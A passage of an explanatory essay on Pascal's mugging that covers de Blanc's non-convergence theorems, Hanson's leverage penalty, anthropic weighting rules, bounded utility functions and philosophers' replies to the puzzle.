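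A reasoner could dismiss a promise of a googolplex lives in the same way only if the story took about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. But replacing "googol" with "googolplex" makes the story hardly any longer. If the whole story takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^-301, and the expected number of lives saved is still a 1 followed by almost a googol zeros.

Yudkowsky argues that the chance of the stranger doing the opposite of what he says would cancel the chance of his doing what he says only if the two were exactly equal, and nothing in the way a simplicity prior assigns probabilities makes them equal. Even if they differed by only 2^-googolplex, multiplying the difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 would leave a number large enough to outweigh everything else the reasoner cares about.

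The reasoner faces this problem even without meeting a stranger, because its prior already includes hypotheses under which any ordinary action has enormous consequences. Suppose its hypotheses have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and stakes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected value, so the total grows without limit.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this happens beyond the example. The agent in the theorem gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and a program can compute a positive lower bound for each probability. The agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower bound. The expected utility of every untried action is then undefined.

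The proof takes an action that the agent has never tried, such as going right, and lets B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for it. Like the busy beaver numbers, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then predicts an outcome whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum doesn't converge.

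The sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than about the family. He says one could avoid the result by dropping this assumption, considering fewer hypotheses, or using a utility function that no program can compute, but he thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

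For the reasoner at the doors, going left and going right would both have undefined values. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that this is worse than being mugged, because one can at least decide to pay the mugger.

### Hanson's counting argument

In the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the fates of vast numbers of people should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to do. Michael Vassar added that this was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky then saw that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

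Yudkowsky's later version of the argument fixes what "sole control" means by two limits. At most ten people share responsibility for any one decision, and at most ten decisions are important enough to settle how a given person's life goes. The counting then goes as follows:

1. Each person's fate depends on at most 10 × 10 = 100 deciders.
2. In a population of M people, there are therefore at most 100 × M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they help decide.
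3. Someone who decides the fate of N people appears as the decider in N of these pairs.
4. At most 100 × M / N people can be in such a position, so a person drawn at random from the population has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them.

If the reasoner regards itself as a random member of the population, its prior for being so influential is at most 100/N. This reduction is the *leverage penalty*. Multiplying that prior by the N lives at stake gives at most 100 lives, however many the stranger promises.

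The two tens are arbitrary, and other values would only change the 100. The population can be any finite size and need not consist of people. Yudkowsky gives the same argument for nodes in a network of causes and effects. In a finite network, few nodes can each have a unique influence on a vast number of others.

A leverage penalty alone does not make expected values converge. If the prior for saving N lives is exactly 1/N, every possible N adds one expected life, and the sum over all N is infinite. The mugger's offer would also be a bargain, at one expected life for five dollars. Yudkowsky jokes that the victim could haggle the mugger down to a penny for 1/500 of the lives. The victim would give this smaller offer a probability 500 times as large, so it would still be worth one expected life.

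He therefore combines the penalty with a simplicity prior. A hypothesis of complexity K in which the reasoner influences N people has a weight of at most about 2^-K × 100/N, and contributes at most 2^-K × 100 expected lives. The simplicity weights add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 100 expected lives.

This combined prior avoids de Blanc's theorem because it has no computable minimum. Calculating a hypothesis's weight requires knowing N, and finding N may mean running a program that never stops. The weight can also fall below the lower bound of roughly 2^-K that a simplicity prior gives to a hypothesis. For example, a claim of influence over 3↑↑↑3 people can be short and still have a prior below 100/3↑↑↑3.

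Critics object that the penalty adjusts beliefs to avoid awkward decisions, when beliefs should depend only on the evidence. Hanson's counting gives the penalty a separate justification, at least for someone who accepts the random draw. Yudkowsky also describes a reality in which the combined prior would match actual frequencies. In that reality, every computable universe would exist to a degree of about 2^-K, divided equally among its parts. He says he is confused about what "degree of existence" could mean.

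### What evidence can overcome

A person alive today may have an enormous influence. Yudkowsky estimates very roughly that the matter in the galaxies our descendants could reach would support 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 people have lived so far, and together they may determine whether any of that future happens. If they share responsibility for it, and there are ten decisions of similar importance, the penalty is 10^12 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

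Ordinary experience supplies the roughly 226 bits of evidence needed to offset this penalty. If life lasts for 10^80 centuries, only about 10^11 of them belong to early inhabitants of Earth. Someone who looks around a room and sees what only an early inhabitant would see therefore has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10^69 to 1. Concluding that one is also among the 10,000 people who do most to prevent human extinction takes only about 23 more bits.

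Simulations could weaken this evidence. If later civilisations run 10^20 simulations of such a room for every original one, only about one in 10^20 people who see such a room is an early inhabitant of Earth. The person's expected influence falls by the same factor, from 10^80 centuries to 10^60. Yudkowsky stresses that the penalty requires only that people who think they have rare influence also think their experiences are at least as rare, not that anyone believe in the simulations.

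With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, no experience could be rare enough to offset the penalty. Yudkowsky's upper limit on the strength of evidence gathered over a century is a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3. Long before the evidence became that strong, the reasoner would more probably be hallucinating.

Still, the reasoner's behaviour can respond to evidence that doesn't convince it. Suppose the stranger opens a hole in the sky, edged with blue fire, and the reasoner judges this sight a billion times more probable if he is telling the truth. Leaving out the simplicity factor and the constant of 100, the results for different promises are:

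| Lives promised | Prior | Credence after the hole in the sky | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-3 | 0.999999 | 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 10^-3 | 10^9 |
| A googolplex | 1 over a googolplex | 10^9 over a googolplex | 10^9 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1/3↑↑↑3 | 10^9/3↑↑↑3 | 10^9 |

Once the number promised is well above a billion, increasing it makes no difference. The reasoner pays five dollars for an expected billion lives and would pay the same for a promise of 3↑↑↑4. The simplicity factor lowers all the large values equally. For a story that takes 30 bits to describe, it would reduce a billion expected lives to about one.

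### A reasoner that never believes what it sees

Yudkowsky considers this better than ignoring the hole in the sky, but he remains uneasy because the reasoner pays while virtually certain that the money will do no good. He uses the name "Pascal's Muggle", after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter novels, for a reasoner that still refuses to pay because no evidence could overcome its prior. But the reasoner that pays is just as unable to believe that it can save so many lives.

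He shows what is wrong with such disbelief through an example without the stranger. A physicist who applies the penalty hears from a colleague who has explained dark energy. The colleague's equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data, but they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. We could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves, so we would have influence over all of them. The physicist concludes that the equations must be false.

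More data would not help. Even if every bit in a petabyte doubled the odds in favour of the equations, the whole petabyte would multiply those odds by only about 10^(2.4 × 10^15), far too little to overcome a prior of one over a googolplex. The colleague suggests that the equations might be true while her own actions have no effect on the future. The physicist replies that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence could hardly be below one in ten trillion.

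The physicist could also keep the equations by supposing that she lives in a simulation run by one of those descendants. Most people with her experiences might then have little influence, and the penalty would no longer count against the equations. But it would be odd for a theory of dark energy to depend on whether the physicist is simulated. ​​

The mugger can argue that anyone whose mind would be changed by the hole in the sky should pay him now, before he has shown them anything. If seeing it would raise their credence to one half, and no experience can multiply the odds by more than 10^(10^26), then their credence must already be at least about 10^-(10^26). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that credence is more than enough to justify paying.

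Yudkowsky says that he would refuse to pay at first but would take the stranger seriously if the sky opened, and he accepts that this is incoherent. He defends it by comparing it to mathematics. Someone may give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a lemma that makes the proof obvious and raise the probability to 91%, without learning anything new about the world. A person with limited computing power can discover in the same way that a prior was a mistake, but has to see the evidence rather than just imagine it.

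An ideal reasoner can't use this excuse, because it has already done all the relevant calculations. For an experience to persuade it of a claim with an extremely low prior, it would have to think the experience almost impossible if the claim were false. That is hard to defend when dreams can produce the same sight. So an ideal reasoner with the leverage penalty could never believe that it was about to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, even if it paid.

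### Whom to count

Soon after Hanson's suggestion, Vassar asked what would happen if the stranger threatened to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs don't receive such offers, so a reasoner that counts only agents has no reason to be surprised that it isn't one of the pigs. If the pigs' suffering adds up, the stakes are even larger, and no penalty offsets them. A commenter in the same thread said that, in general, Hanson's argument works only if one counts the same things when measuring value as when asking who one might have been.

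Counting nodes in a causal network deals with the pigs, since each pig contains many nodes. It also deals with a threat to make one person suffer for 3↑↑↑3 years, if each moment of suffering has its own node. It doesn't clearly deal with the case in *tactics against antipascal mugging*, where one person suffers with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. If an ordinary brain can hold that much suffering, there are no extra nodes to count. One can deny that a brain can hold that much, but this assumes a limit on value that doesn't follow from counting nodes.

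In the later discussion, Carl Shulman raised a deeper problem about worlds with enormous stakes in which nobody else shares the reasoner's observations. Suppose the N people whose lives are at stake all wear tags marked "powerless", and the reasoner has no tag. If the stranger's story is true, the reasoner can then be certain that it is the one with the power, however large N is.

Whether the penalty survives depends on how the reasoner weighs worlds against each other. It could treat itself as a random draw from everyone in each world, or it could weight each world by the number of people in it who have exactly its evidence. The second rule is the *self-indication assumption*. For three worlds that start with equal weights, the two rules give:

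| World | Random draw from everyone | Weighting by copies of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner alone, with little at stake | 1 | 1 |
| The reasoner and N people with tags, whose fate it decides | 1/(N + 1) | 1 |
| N copies of the reasoner, each with little at stake | 1 | N |

With a random draw, the missing tag is strong evidence against the stranger's world, because almost everyone there has a tag. This reasoning preserves the penalty, but it also leads to the *Doomsday argument*, proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter, which says that we should expect humanity to have a shorter future because we would be surprisingly early if it had a vast one. Yudkowsky suspected that treating the missing tag as evidence would lead to such arguments.

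Weighting by copies avoids the Doomsday argument, but it makes the stranger's world as probable as the world where the reasoner is alone, and improbable only compared with the world of N copies. Shulman points out that Hanson himself accepts weighting by copies. Shulman adds that an agent who expects its copies to choose as it does could instead multiply the ordinary stakes in the world of N copies by N, which would also stop the stranger's world from dominating.

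This rule also has a convergence problem. A short program can create 3↑↑↑3 copies of the reasoner, so the number of copies can grow faster than the simplicity prior shrinks, just as the stakes can. The weights of all the worlds may then have no finite total, and without one the reasoner cannot turn them into probabilities. The random draw is the better foundation for the penalty, although it leads to the Doomsday argument.

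Bystanders who see the same sky should be about as sceptical of the stranger's story as his victim is, even though they have no influence over the N people. If the story is true, only a handful of the N people can be standing in that street, so a random draw makes the bystanders' position about as rare as the victim's.

### Limiting value instead of belief

A bounded utility function makes the penalty unnecessary for convergence. If no outcome can be worth more than 10^12 lives, a story with probability 10^-30 adds at most 10^-18 lives to the expected value of paying, whatever number the stranger names. The reasoner can then keep an ordinary simplicity prior, along with the lower bounds that follow from it, and believe the physicist's equations.

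With a bound of a googolplex lives, expected values would converge, but the reasoner would still give the stranger five dollars. A bound low enough to prevent this makes the reasoner nearly indifferent between outcomes that differ enormously in scale. When a commenter in the original thread said that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies didn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky mocked this as a failure to respond to scale.

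Others find the indifference reasonable. Suppose humanity can have 10^100 happy lives for certain, or a 10% chance of 10^102 and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. An agent that values every life equally takes the gamble, because the expected number of lives is ten times higher. Most people would surely refuse. Vassar suggested a different reason for a limit, which is that any number of identical lives should count as one. There are far fewer than 3↑↑↑↑3 possible distinct human lives. Debate about such limits continues, and the October 2025 posts *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3: Bounded Utility Functions* and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* link to Yudkowsky's original puzzle.

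Wei Dai proposed in the same thread that people should matter less the more information it takes to locate them. Since the weights of everyone in a universe can't add up to more than the universe's prior probability, expected values stay finite. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then become more valuable by putting a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai conceded this was a serious problem, but noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost the same factor.

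A blunter approach is to assume that large stakes are improbable. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the promised payoff, which limits the possible loss. Some would go further and give infinite stakes a probability of zero. Even after a million years in heaven, a person who did this would still have to be certain that it would end. Supporters compare the assumption to the preference for simple hypotheses, which experience can't justify either, because learning from experience already relies on it.

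Yudkowsky objected to assuming that great harm is improbable. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to calculate whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and they couldn't dismiss the danger as improbable just because it would kill everyone. Hanson's penalty would not have led them to dismiss it. The penalty for a few billion lives is about thirty bits, and the physicists had far more than thirty bits of evidence that they were the people building the bomb.

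### The debate among philosophers

Nick Bostrom brought the puzzle into academic philosophy in 2009 with a dialogue in which a mugger offers Blaise Pascal a quintillion days of happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this number is too small to raise the real problem, since he would give the mugger's promise a probability below 10^-18. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue with rewards that have no limit.

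Their Pascal begins with something like a leverage penalty. He gives the mugger a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) of delivering x days of bliss, so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day in expectation. He also gives a probability of 1/2^x to the mugger promising x days. The mugger then says that his boss has arranged for 2^x other people to silently promise Pascal the same x days. These extra promises cancel the factor of 1/2^x, so every large x adds almost a millionth of a day to Pascal's expected bliss, and the sum over all x diverges. It still diverges if Pascal divides it by 10^18 because the story is absurd.

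Pascal switches to a probability that falls exponentially with x, so the sum converges again. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, because Pascal's only reason for the new formula is that he doesn't want to pay. Hanson's argument would give Pascal an independent reason for a penalty, but it doesn't apply directly, since all the bliss goes to Pascal himself. To use it, he would have to count moments of life instead of people, and argue that few moments can decide what happens in a vast number of others.

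Hiller and Hasan prefer a reply based on symmetry. For every unlikely reward that Pascal might get for paying, there is an equally unlikely one he might get for refusing, perhaps from another stranger who admires his caution. The mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the rewards for paying. They add that someone with such powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence that he lacks them.

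This is persuasive about an ordinary mugger in an alley. It is less persuasive once the sky has opened, because the evidence then supports one side more than the other. The argument also has a mathematical problem. Hiller and Hasan compare the total value of the unlikely outcomes on each side, but those totals don't exist if utilities are unbounded and the prior is of the kind that de Blanc considers.

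They reject the simpler policy of ignoring all very small probabilities, because one can divide any risk into tiny parts. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any moment in the next few seconds. The chance that he does so in a particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal should still step back.

Hiller and Hasan also discuss Dylan Balfour's 2021 argument that expected utility theory would require us to make even our smallest decisions for the sake of humanity's long-term future. The leverage penalty does little to block this argument, because the stakes are closer to 10^80 than to 3↑↑↑3 and people have plenty of evidence that they live early enough to affect that future.

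### The effect on plain act credences

The leverage penalty applies to being in an influential position, whether or not one uses the influence. Let L be the hypothesis that the reasoner could save N lives by paying. Its credence that it will pay is then

P(pay) = P(L) × P(pay | L) + P(not L) × P(pay | not L)

If the penalty makes P(L) tiny, the first term is almost 0 and P(not L) is almost 1, so the credence in paying is nearly what it would be if the stranger were certainly lying. After the sky opens, the reasoner may be 99% sure that it will pay, while its credence that it will pay and thereby save 3↑↑↑3 lives is about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. If evidence has overcome the penalty, as it can for stakes of 10^80, the reasoner can also have an ordinary credence that it will pay and thereby save the lives.

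A prior that penalised large *outcomes*, and not just influential positions, would change a reasoner's plain credences about its own acts. Suppose a reasoner has a button that will save a googolplex lives if pressed, unless the button is broken, which has a probability of one in a million. Ignoring the stakes, the reasoner is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone. The penalty nearly eliminates the possibility that it presses a working button. Almost all the remaining probability is on not pressing, so its credence in pressing falls to about one in a million.

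The reasoner would then be confident that it won't press the button, though it has learned nothing about its own habits or motives. If it followed evidential decision theory, it would also see little point in pressing, because it would expect the button to be broken if it did. This is much like the cosmic ray problem. Even here, its credence that it will press stays near one in a million instead of becoming astronomically small, however many lives are at stake, because the button might be broken.

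The longer description does pose a problem for the thesis that available actions never have astronomically small credences. If the stranger is telling the truth, the reasoner would save 3↑↑↑3 lives if it chose to, so saving them is an available action. That action is also easy to describe and clearly distinct from refusing, yet the leverage penalty gives it a credence far below one over a googolplex. In response, a defender of the thesis can restrict it to actions that the reasoner knows to be available, such as handing over the money or walking through an unlocked door.
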